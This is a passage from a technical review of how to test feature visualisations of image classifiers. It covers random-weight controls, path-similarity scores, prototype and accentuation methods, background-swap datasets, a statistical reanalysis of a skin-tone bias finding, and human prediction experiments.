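Patterns that come from the architecture or the optimisation should also appear in an untrained network. Researchers have used the same idea to test saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of a photograph that affect the output. Some of these maps look convincing only because they trace the edges in the photograph, which they would do for any network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a check from Adebayo and colleagues that replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input, and compares the map with the original after each layer. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. The paper's own heatmaps passed, since their correlation with the originals fell below 0.5 as soon as the final classification layer was random.

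*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* applies a simpler version to feature visualisation. It shows images for randomly chosen neurons from several layers of a vision transformer with random weights, next to images from five trained models of the same size. In the trained models, early layers mostly gave simple patterns, while later layers gave textures, object-like patterns or abstract shapes, depending on how the model was trained. The comparison is by eye, and although every run used 400 steps and the same smoothness penalty, the step size was 1.0 for two of the trained models and 0.1 for the rest.

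If a pattern also appears when the network's weights are random, training isn't needed to produce it. That is enough to reject a claim such as "the network has learned to detect grids", but it doesn't show that the pattern is an artefact. Zero padding affects random filters too, so a dark rim could appear in an untrained network and still reflect a real response to the border.

If the pattern disappears in an untrained network, it depends on the trained weights, but it may still be an artefact. Engstrom and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained networks suggested that much of the static in class images also depends on learned weights. Static may therefore pass this check even when it results from a quirk of the network that photographs never trigger.

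Under a penalty on squared pixel values, a pixel's contrast is proportional to its gradient. If the random network's gradients are a tenth as large as the trained network's, its image may be almost blank for that reason alone. To make the comparison fair, one should scale the response so that the typical gradients match, or try several penalty strengths. Using several random networks also helps, because each is only one random draw.

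The untrained-network control can show less when the visualisation uses a learned image prior. An image generator guided by an untrained unit will draw some ordinary picture, but rarely a dog, so the control doesn't show whether the generator tends to put dogs on lawns. Comparing two priors tests this better.

A more demanding version follows the saliency check and randomises only the last layer. The "golden retriever" logit then becomes a random mixture of features the network learned. If the images for such mixtures are still full of eyes and fur, visualising almost any output of this network will produce them, so their presence in the golden retriever image is weak evidence that the network associates them with golden retrievers in particular. Grass that appears with the trained last layer but not with random ones would be stronger evidence.

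### Comparing internal activations

A photograph of a cat and a class image for "cat" can produce the same logit by different means. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes nearly white images with a few optimised marks that an image encoder places very close to a target, even though people see nothing of the target in them. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply in the middle before recovering. They conclude that the encoder can reach the same output by two separate routes.

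The same blending would be an easy test for a class image, but it needs a control because any blend of two pictures looks odd. If blending the class image with a cat photograph lowers the cat logit much more than blending two cat photographs does, the class image probably activates the logit in a different way from the photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues look inside the network instead. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate similar units along the way to the output, and a good class image for "cat" should activate those units too. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. For two inputs and a layer with *n* values, and with no ties, it is

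ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a value's rank for one input and its rank for the other. Suppose four units have activations 9, 4, 2 and 0 for a photograph and 90, 3, 7 and 1 for a class image. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4. Two of the units differ by one rank each, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The first unit responds ten times as strongly to the class image, and this has no effect on the result.

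A raw correlation is hard to judge, because even a cat and an aeroplane have something in common in most layers. Geirhos and colleagues therefore scale it:

path similarity = (ρ_generated − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different).

Here ρ_generated compares class images with photographs of their class, ρ_same compares photographs within a class, and ρ_different compares photographs from different classes. A score of 1 means the class image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs from other classes do.

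They used the 2017 method to generate ten images for each of ten randomly chosen classes of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), and compared them with photographs that the network classified correctly. Comparing all the photographs from different classes would alone have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample. The class images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

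Low scores in the earliest layers would be excusable, since a drawing of a cat can have unusual edges and colours and still show a cat. Low scores in the middle layers are harder to excuse, because units there supposedly respond to textures and parts of objects. The rise in the final layers is less encouraging than it looks, because the optimisation maximises an output of the last layer, and the layers just before it must produce activations that raise that output, however the image achieves this.

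To check whether any unusual picture would fail, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the measurement of similarity within a class, first with newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes and then with photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than class images resemble photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore can't explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues accept that class images might be much further from the training data than either set, but that would hardly be a defence of them.

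Layout is another possible explanation. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, so two pictures with the same content in different places can get a low correlation. Photographs of a class also vary in layout, which the scaling partly allows for, but unlike the class image, they don't fill the whole frame with eyes. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the failure is due to layout. If the score rose to near 1, the class image would contain the right features in an unnatural arrangement, which is a much milder fault than containing the wrong features.

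### Prototype generation

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, replied that better class images do pass. They work at the company Leap Laboratories, and they call their images prototypes. The method is simple:

1. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the network considers all classes about equally likely.
2. Apply a random scaling, rotation and shift to the image.
3. Compute the class logit, and subtract a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels.
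4. Move the pixels along the gradient and repeat steps 2 to 4, for 512 steps in all.

They don't use the Fourier basis, because they found that it made the images less representative of their classes. To evaluate the method, they took 11 random ImageNet classes and averaged the activations of 100 photographs from each. They then computed the rank correlation between this class average and the prototype, individual photographs of the class, and photographs of other classes. These are the averages over all layers, with the scaled score worked out from them:

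| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of different classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Scaled score of the prototypes | 1.44 | 1.60 |

For ResNet-18 the calculation is (0.54 − 0.41)/(0.50 − 0.41) = 0.13/0.09, or about 1.44, though rounding in the three averages allows anything from about 1.3 to 1.6. The reported spread of each average (0.05 or 0.06) is also larger than the prototypes' lead of 0.04 over photographs. The prototypes therefore seem to have done at least about as well as photographs, which would still put the result far from 0.

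Scaling the averages gives a different result from averaging the layers' scaled scores. In the raw results, the three curves lie close together for most of the network and separate only near the end. Where the correlations for same-class and different-class photographs differ by only 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the prototype's correlation moves its scaled score by 0.5. Large changes in the scaled curve in the early layers can therefore reflect very small differences in correlation.

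Ranks also discard the strength of the activations, so Tagade and Rumbelow also summed the absolute differences from the class average. By that measure, prototypes were closer to the average than individual photographs in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1. The good result therefore doesn't depend entirely on ignoring strength, though it holds in a smaller share of layers in Inception-V1, the network Geirhos and colleagues tested.

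### Why a generated image can beat photographs

A synthetic image can easily score above 1, which means that it matches a class more closely than photographs of that class do. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and an equally strong pattern unique to that photograph, and that different classes have nothing in common. Using ordinary correlation for simplicity, two photographs of the class then correlate at 0.5, and a photograph correlates with the class average at 0.71. An image that produced only the shared pattern would correlate with the class average at 1, so its scaled score would be 1/0.71, or 1.41.

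So a score of 1.4 may only mean that the prototype has fewer individual details, such as a particular pose or an unusual background, than a photograph. It doesn't mean the prototype is more natural.

Tagade and Rumbelow compared their images with a class average, whereas Geirhos and colleagues used individual photographs, and averages tend to give higher correlations. In the same simple example, scaling cancels out this difference. The image with only the shared pattern correlates with individual photographs at 0.71, and 0.71/0.5 is again 1.41. The difference may not cancel exactly for rank correlations in a real network.

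Three examples in the paper also suggest that the generation method matters more than the reference. Tagade and Rumbelow used Lucent to make images for the same network and classes, and measured them in the same way:

| Class | Prototype | Lucent image |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three Lucent images fall below 0.41, the average for photographs of entirely different classes. Three examples are few, but the gap is large, and it shows that optimising an image does not necessarily lead to a low score in Geirhos and colleagues' test.

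### When the score is also the target

The prototypes' high path similarity scores are weaker evidence that the method works because Tagade and Rumbelow also used path similarity to choose their settings. They tried 125 combinations of random scaling, rotation and shift on the class "goldfish" in ResNet-18, and kept the one whose prototype scored highest. That combination scales the image by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, rotates it by up to 180° and shifts it by up to half its width.

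This is not a serious flaw, because goldfish is not among the 11 test classes used for the reported scores. Inception-V1, which played no part in the choice, also gave an even higher scaled score than ResNet-18, so the settings evidently work for other classes and another network. The five best combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564, so choosing the best of them made little difference. However, the paper lists only those five, and without a typical combination's score it is hard to say how much the search improved the method.

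The high path similarity carries over, but the settings were chosen to produce it, so it doesn't establish that the prototypes show more accurately what the classifier uses. The selection may even have introduced new oddities. With rotations of up to 180°, an object has to excite the logit at any angle, so the prototype gives little evidence of whether the classifier prefers upright goldfish. An independent judgement of the prototypes needs evidence that had no role in choosing the settings. Tests on photographs, such as the one they ran on an interpretation of their "academic gown" image, are more useful for this than another correlation.

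A later method also did well on path similarity. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever in it excites the unit, by maximising

f(τ(x)) − λ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖,

where *a* is the vector of activations in one chosen layer and τ is a random transformation, the same for both images. The second term pulls the activations in that layer towards those of the photograph. The resulting images were closer, on average, to natural images of the class than the natural images were to each other, and the paper calls them "supernatural". With λ = 0 they drifted away from natural images and behaved more like conventional feature visualisations.

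The effect of λ shows that the penalty works as intended. It also shows that the score is partly a target of the method, as it was for the prototypes, but more directly, because the optimisation itself rewards agreement with a photograph's activations. The paper usefully warns that the changes to a photograph don't necessarily show what the network had found in it. For example, exaggerating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana adds features of a school bus, although the iguana had inhibited that logit.

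VITAL matches activations instead of maximising a response, and Görgün and colleagues also used activations as part of their evaluation of it. They mapped photographs of five dog breeds by their features in a late layer. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct clusters, while all the images made with the Fourier method fell on one point away from the photographs. Images from DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, fell in the correct clusters too, but it was hard to recognise a dog in them.

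The ResNet50 results show the same problem. DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL when it was computed from ResNet50's own features (36 against 59, where lower is better). But CLIP, which neither method had optimised for, recognised only 30% of DeepInversion's images, compared with 67% of VITAL's. Ranking methods by the activations they optimise for can therefore give the reverse of the ranking from a separate model. CLIP's results don't establish what ResNet50 uses, but they show that a close match to one network's activations leaves much about an image undetermined.

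### What a pass is worth

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary for trust but not sufficient. In their counterexample, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass and ignores the cow. A visualisation of that unit showing a realistic cow on grass would pass the check because it would activate the network much as the photographs do. The reader would then wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

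The fault lies in what the measure captures, not in the details of the correlation. Path similarity measures whether the whole picture resembles photographs of the class, including any background they share, but not which part of the picture the unit responds to. A photograph of the class passes by definition, which is why methods that stay close to photographs have such an advantage.

A class image must pass this test before the whole picture can be taken as an account of how the network processes photographs, but a single pattern in an image that fails may still be real. The birdless feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues generated for "hummingbird" might well score badly against photographs of hummingbirds, even though classifiers did give real feeders that label. A low score is a good reason to distrust a class image, but a specific suspicion about grass is still worth keeping if the grass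 keeps appearing under different seeds and constraints and disappears with random weights.

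## Testing a suspected feature on natural images

Grass may still seem a plausible feature after repeat runs and comparisons with untrained networks, but only tests on photographs can show whether it is a real one. The easiest tests use unedited photographs and show what accompanies a strong response. Stronger tests edit the photographs and can show what causes the response, as long as the network isn't reacting to the editing itself.

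### Looking beyond the strongest photographs

People usually begin by comparing the generated image with the photographs that activate the unit most. The LENS Project, a website about a ResNet50, does this for every ImageNet class. It shows a generated image for each of the ten most important concepts in a class, and clicking one brings up crops of photographs that activate the same concept. For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle, which the site calls a bias. The crops help people catch misnamed patterns, as they would if the crops for the supposed handle showed spoons.

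The photographs that produce the strongest responses share a weakness with class images, though. They tend to contain everything that raises the response, such as a dog and grass together. Photographs that produce moderate responses are more useful because they more often contain one without the other. The tennis feature that Zhou and colleagues sampled is a good reason to look at them, because it showed courts at moderate responses and balls at high ones.

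One could take 200 new photographs of golden retrievers, sort them by logit, divide them into five groups of 40, and ask someone who can't see the logits to mark the ones with grass. If 30 photographs in the top group and 29 in the bottom group show grass, then grass is merely common in photographs of golden retrievers. If the count falls steadily from 30 to 8, grass is correlated with a high logit, but sorting photographs can't show whether it is the cause. People tend to photograph dogs on lawns whole and in daylight, and dogs indoors from close up and in poor light, so the logit might depend on the visible legs or the lighting instead.

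For vision transformers, whole photographs are often too coarse to show what a feature detects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer of three transformers, and labelled about 6,600 of them by hand. Early features often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the photograph that activates such a feature most gives little idea of what it detects. Showing the most activating patches as well made the features much easier to interpret. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners when they are well aligned with the patch grid, but not when the same corner is split across several patches.

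In deeper layers, a patch's activations also depend on the rest of the picture. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) measured how unstable the representations of background patches were in DINOv2 models, using four crops of each of 900 images. In the middle of a small model, average instability was 0.310 for background within 4 to 16 pixels of an object and 0.228 for background at least 64 pixels away. A patch of lawn beside a dog may therefore activate a unit partly because of the dog. Lawn patches far from any object, or in photographs without a dog, are better for testing whether the unit responds to grass.

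### Strengthening what a photograph already contains

Feature accentuation, which exaggerates whatever in a photograph excites the unit, helps to choose which part of the photograph to edit. *Feature Accentuation* describes three choices that keep the result looking natural:

1. The procedure adjusts the image in the Fourier basis.
2. At every step it applies 16 random transformations, mainly crops of different sizes, and averages the results. Small crops sharpen the added detail, but using only small crops fills the picture with tiny unrelated objects.
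3. The penalty that holds activations close to the photograph's uses a fairly early layer.

The result depends heavily on the layer at which the penalty compares the image with the photograph. Comparing pixels leaves only faint patterns spread over the whole picture. Comparing activations in a very late layer allows new objects to appear, because many different pictures produce similar activations there. With an early or intermediate layer, the changes concentrate on details that already affect the unit. The penalty's strength also needs tuning, because too weak a penalty lets the image drift away from the photograph and too strong a penalty prevents any visible change.

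The size of the change is a poor measure of whether a photograph contains the feature. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly hardly changes, because there is little to exaggerate, whereas the iguana photograph acquired parts of a school bus. The paper therefore adds a mask that shows the changes only in regions that contributed to the unit's response to the original photograph, as estimated by an attribution method. The paper scales the mask using many photographs, so a photograph in which no region contributes much can stay almost entirely masked.

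Feature accentuation is most useful for explaining individual mistakes. One network classified a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" turned the shop's wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. The network also classified a picture of archery as a chainsaw, apparently because the arrows' orange tips resembled a handle and their grey shafts a blade. Both explanations can be tested by covering the curtain or recolouring the tips.

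A small experiment with people supports the method only weakly. It used photographs that excited a feature strongly but were unlike the feature's top photographs. After seeing an explanation of such a photograph, participants chose which of two similar pictures would also excite the feature. They were correct in 58.4% of trials with accentuated images, 55.9% with the feature's top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports that accentuation did significantly better on average, but the standard errors are about five points, so its lead over the top photographs could easily be due to chance. The paper also warns that the method's penalty may make spurious features harder to find, since revealing one may require an image that departs from the original photograph.

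### Covering or removing the pattern

The simplest edit is to cover the grass in photographs of dogs and see whether the dog logit falls. However, the logit could also fall because of the cover itself. A grey rectangle, for example, adds sharp edges and may look like a sign or a screen.

The same problem arises when one removes the object to test the background alone. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in three ways, each with a drawback. They painted the object's bounding box black, which adds a large rectangle. They filled the box with copies of the surrounding background, which adds repetition and seams. They blacked out the object along its outline, which leaves its silhouette, so a network could still recognise a bird by its shape. Because these drawbacks differ, agreement between the methods is more convincing than a large effect from one.

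Adding noise to part of a picture makes that part harder to recognise but keeps the layout. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) compared noise on the object with noise on the background. On average, classifiers were more sensitive to noise on the object, but on some photographs background noise did far more damage, even to highly accurate models. An average over many photographs can therefore hide the cases that matter most to someone investigating a suspicious class image.

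Half-covered pictures cause a further problem, because a network can react strongly to them even when the complete background has no effect on its answer. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) compared a network's responses to pairs of pictures showing the same object on different backgrounds. You started from a common blurred image and gradually revealed both pictures, either by sharpening everything at once or by uncovering one region after another, and recorded the difference between the two responses along the way. Uncovering by region raised the total difference by nearly 80% compared with sharpening, although both methods started and ended with the same pictures. The part that agreed in direction with the final difference barely changed, while the part from pairs with almost no final difference grew more than fourfold.

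It is therefore better to replace the grass with something plausible, such as paving, than to blank it out. As with the dumbbell's arm, the test also needs a control edit to an area of the same size elsewhere outside the object.

Finding no effect is harder to interpret, because another cue in the photograph can produce the same response. Suppose a lawn and a tennis ball each raise the dog logit by 2, but together they also raise it by only 2. Removing either one from a photograph that contains both leaves the logit unchanged, although the network responds to both. Covering both at once, or adding one to a photograph that has neither, would reveal the effect.

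### Inserting the pattern where it was missing

Inserting the pattern into an image tests whether it can raise the response without the things that usually appear with it. For example, a pasted baseball made GoogLeNet classify a whale as a shark. The same study compared the baseball with patches of noise, which is the right control. The pasted object should also have a realistic size and position, because a network may react to a floating baseball for several reasons.

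Photographs that naturally contain the context without the object avoid the editing problem. The 2025 transformer study used them to test interpretations for seven ImageNet classes with known context features, including graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus for "koala" and water jets for "fireboat". For each class, the researchers traced which internal features led to the prediction on a single image, picked the one that seemed to represent the context, and switched it off.

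They then measured how well the class score separated photographs of the object from photographs of the context alone. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a random object photograph scores higher than a random context photograph. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, so the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 15% to 10%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap or a generated image, because it shows that one internal feature accounts for a good part of the errors on real photographs. Even so, a feature labelled "graffiti" may also respond to other painted lettering.

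Xiao and colleagues tried an extreme form of insertion by searching for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made the classifier choose the background's class. The worst insect backgrounds made a ResNet50 label up to 52% of other objects "insect". Because these backgrounds were chosen to mislead the classifier, the figures don't measure how often ordinary backgrounds do so.

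### Swapping the background and keeping the object

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to measure the ordinary effect of backgrounds. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, with 450 test images in each. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, which were of the same class in Mixed-Same and of a randomly chosen class in Mixed-Rand. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

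A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of the Mixed-Same ones and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand ones. Only the 6-point drop between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand comes from changing the background's class. Without the Mixed-Same control, someone would blame misleading backgrounds for the full 20-point drop.

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) repeats the test with newer image encoders trained on pictures paired with text. A simple classifier on top of each encoder learned the nine classes from the original photographs.

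| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, trained on ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| InfoNCE encoder (2026) | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP encoder (2026) | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |

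The newer encoders still lose 11 or 12 points when the background's class changes. The paper's own encoder lost the least between Original and Mixed-Rand (17.2 points, against 18.1 for SigLIP), which the paper presents as greater robustness to backgrounds. But it lost slightly more than SigLIP between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand (11.3 points against 11.1), so its advantage seems to come from coping better with pasted pictures.

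Xiao and colleagues also estimate that an ordinarily trained classifier needs the background for about 35% of images. They count an image if the classifier gets the original right and the Mixed-Rand version wrong. Some of these errors occur because the pasting damaged the object, so the true share is probably lower. Lei You's audit of 72 models on the same dataset uses a stricter rule, counting an image only if the model gets the Mixed-Same version right and the random background then changes the answer or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. A switch to the new background's own class is stronger evidence that the model relies on the background, because a badly cut object could lead to any wrong answer.

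*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested how background changes affect models that match images with text, using 23,176 pictures of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The birds' size and position stayed fixed. Switching to another background of the same type changed a model's margin for its original answer 60% to 72% as much as switching between land and water. Without this same-type control, most of the change in margin would have looked like a response to land or water. The paper cautions that traces of the pasting limit what the test can show about causes.

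### Choosing the class and the photographs

An average over classes is weak evidence about the one class whose generated image looked suspicious. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds. Most classes that depended strongly on background in one version also did in the others, but there were exceptions, including one class that lost about 20% of its accuracy in one version and 80% in another. A result for a popular network therefore doesn't replace a test of the network being studied.

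*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and ran 40 ImageNet classifiers on the results. To check the pasting, Li also cut out each object and pasted it back into its own photograph, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. On a set of new photographs, 6 of the 20 classifiers under evaluation failed this check.

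The other 20 classifiers had already been used to find the most harmful way of assigning one background to each object, which included putting aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. On the new photographs, the remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random assignments and 43.7% with the harmful one. Accuracy dropped for all 14, but less for those with higher ImageNet accuracy.

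Li's results for dogs show why seeing grass in a class image is not enough to conclude that grass affects accuracy. The first 20 classifiers recognised dogs on grass only 0.3 percentage points more often than dogs on plain grey, although grass is this field's favourite example of context. None of the eight backgrounds changed the figure by much more than two points. For aeroplanes, by contrast, buildings lowered accuracy by 51 points, though clouds lowered it by only 4. The dog test counted every breed as "dog", so it could have missed a change in the logit of one breed.

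The study also shows why a hypothesis should be tested on new photographs rather than the ones that suggested it. There were 40,320 possible assignments, and the worst of so many will look bad partly by luck. On the photographs used for the search, the drop was 7.4 points, but its lower bound was only 1.3 after allowing for the search. On the new photographs, the drop was 6.6 points, with a lower bound of 4.2. Someone who scrolls through hundreds of class images and tests the strangest one is doing a similar search, and needs new photographs for the same reason.

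### A worked case: gowns, mortarboards and faces

Tagade and Rumbelow used their prototype method to generate class images for ResNet-18, drew two predictions from them, and tested both on photographs. The image for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more reliably on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned ones. The image for "mortarboard", the flat square graduation cap, showed a much less prominent face, so they also predicted that the network would often label a photograph of a mortarboard and a face as "academic gown".

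To test the first prediction, they collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet and tried to match them in quality, setting and size. To test the second, they compared photographs of mortarboards with and without a face, and made sure those with faces contained no gowns.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Mean probability of "academic gown" | Mean probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
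| Gowns, lighter-skinned wearers | 72.5% | 0.62 | Not reported |
| Gowns, darker-skinned wearers | 60% | 0.54 | Not reported |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both results went in the predicted direction. The gap in the first is 12.5 points, and with 50 photographs per group its standard error is

√(0.725 × 0.275/50 + 0.60 × 0.40/50) ≈ 0.094,

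or 9.4 points. The gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 31 points. If the network were equally accurate for both groups, a gap at least this large would still appear in roughly 18% of such experiments. This is weak evidence for a bias, and equally weak evidence against one.

The count is also a problem, because 72.5% of 50 photographs is 36.25. The figures would fit 29 and 24 correct answers out of 40, in which case the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

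With separate groups, a gap of this size would equal two standard errors if each group had about 110 photographs. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12.5 points at the usual 5% significance level would require about 220 in each.

Paired photographs would be more efficient than two separate groups. Suppose someone edits 100 photographs to make a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned version of each. The network gets 16 right only in the lighter version, 4 right only in the darker one, and the other 80 either right in both or wrong in both. Its accuracy is then 12 percentage points higher on the lighter versions. Because only the 20 disagreements add to the uncertainty, that gap is 2.8 standard errors, compared with about 1.8 for a similar gap between two separate groups of 100. Pairing also keeps the gown, the pose and the setting the same, which careful matching can only approximate.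 A second edit should change the shade of something irrelevant, such as a wall, since the network might be responding to contrast instead of skin.

Even a firmly established gap wouldn't prove that the face in the class image revealed its cause. The network might recognise many kinds of clothing less reliably on darker-skinned people, perhaps because photographs of them are more often underexposed. One could check this by repeating the test on a garment whose class image shows no face. Tagade and Rumbelow looked at the ImageNet training photographs and report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented. This makes a bias in the network more plausible, but the network may not have learned from this imbalance.

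The evidence for the second prediction is better. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but the smallest groups that could produce these percentages have 13 photographs without a face and 44 with one. With groups that small, the gap of 21.8 points would be about 2.2 standard errors, and with 50 photographs in each group it would be 2.9. The probabilities also fit the prediction, since "academic gown" rose by 0.20 and "mortarboard" fell by 0.10 when a face was present.

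The face may not be responsible. A mortarboard without a face is often the main subject of its photograph, while one on somebody's head is smaller and tilted, with shoulders and other graduates around it. Any of these differences could raise the probability of "academic gown". Photographing the same graduates from the front and from behind, and cropping above the gown, would remove the face while keeping most of the rest constant. If "academic gown" were just as likely from behind, the face would not be the cause, and the class image would have led to a correct prediction for the wrong reason.

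### From test results to a verdict

The table below matches the possible results to the four kinds of pattern introduced at the start: artefacts of the optimisation or prior, responses to the architecture, context features and object features. "No effect" means that the test ruled out an effect large enough to matter, which usually takes more than 50 photographs per group.

| Result | Kind of pattern |
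|---|---|
| Neither adding the pattern nor removing it has more effect than the control edit | Artefact of the optimisation or the prior |
| The strongest photographs often contain it, but adding and removing it have no effect | Artefact, probably from a learned prior; in photographs it merely accompanies a real feature |
| It changes the response to photographs only beside the border, and the effect disappears when the padding changes | Response to the architecture |
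| Removing it lowers the response more than the control edit does, and it lies outside the labelled object | Context feature |
| It raises the logit in photographs that don't contain the object | Context feature, and sufficient by itself if the label changes too |
| Accuracy is lower on random-class backgrounds than on same-class ones | Some context feature, though not necessarily the suspected one |
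| Accuracy falls equally on both kinds of background | Effect of the pasting, so no verdict on the pattern |
| Removing it lowers the response more than the control edit does, and it is part of the labelled object | Feature of the object |

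## How far people and mathematics can predict a unit from its visualisation

Tests on photographs are slow because each one checks only one suspected feature in one network. If generated images were informative enough, people could use them to predict how a unit would respond to new photographs, and test only the doubtful cases. Several groups have measured how well people make such predictions, and Geirhos and colleagues proved mathematical limits on what a visualisation can guarantee.

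### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment of this kind on hidden units, using channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly excite a channel and nine that produce its lowest responses. The references were either photographs or images generated with the 2017 method. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and picked the one they thought excites it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

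| Experiment | Correct with generated references | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First (10 people), nine images from each end | 82% | 92% |
| Second (23 people), nine images from each end | 72% | 91% |
| Second, one strongly exciting image only | 64% | 73% |

People who saw no reference images answered correctly close to 50% of the time, so the generated images clearly helped those who saw them. Photographs helped more, and people who saw them also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average and were more often certain. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Neither did using channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret, which eases the worry that published examples are unusually clear.

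The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the correct answer is itself a photograph that strongly activates the channel, so it tends to look like the reference photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because people want to understand how units behave on them. That is fair, but the task also lets participants answer correctly for the wrong reason. If all the top photographs show dogs on lawns, a participant can match dog to dog and be right every time, even if the channel responds only to the lawn.

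### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Optimisation is supposed to show which part of a photograph a unit responds to, such as the lawn rather than the dog. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduces the channel's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excites the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to the lawn should pick the copy with the lawn uncovered.

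Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine generated images | 68% (67% in the paper's results section) |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four generated images | 66–67% |
| Photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch | 66–67% |

Generated images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Much of the 60% probably comes from common sense about photographs. Always choosing the copy whose main object is uncovered gives about 63%, as does always choosing the copy with the square over the plainer area, and neither rule requires any knowledge of the channel.

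People did no better with blurred photographs, even though these mark the patch that matters most, which suggests that the visualisations are not the whole problem. The two first authors, who had designed the task, were only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers. For many channels, it may be hard to see what the references have in common, or the two squares may make little difference to the response. People did tend to be more accurate when the responses to the two copies were further apart. Because the best scores were so close to the baseline, and each average was uncertain by about 4 points, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for generated images, but it is evidence against a large one.

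The 174-person test in which MACO's images helped people used the same task, but with class outputs instead of hidden channels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that accuracy in that test also depended on which network people were judging, so a good result on one classifier may not carry over to another.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original choice between two photographs on a much larger scale. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet to a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

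People answered correctly about 80% of the time with photographs as references, and photographs helped more than generated images for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. People did significantly better with generated images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 than with those from the ordinary one, which fits the cleaner images that such networks produce, but photographs still helped far more.

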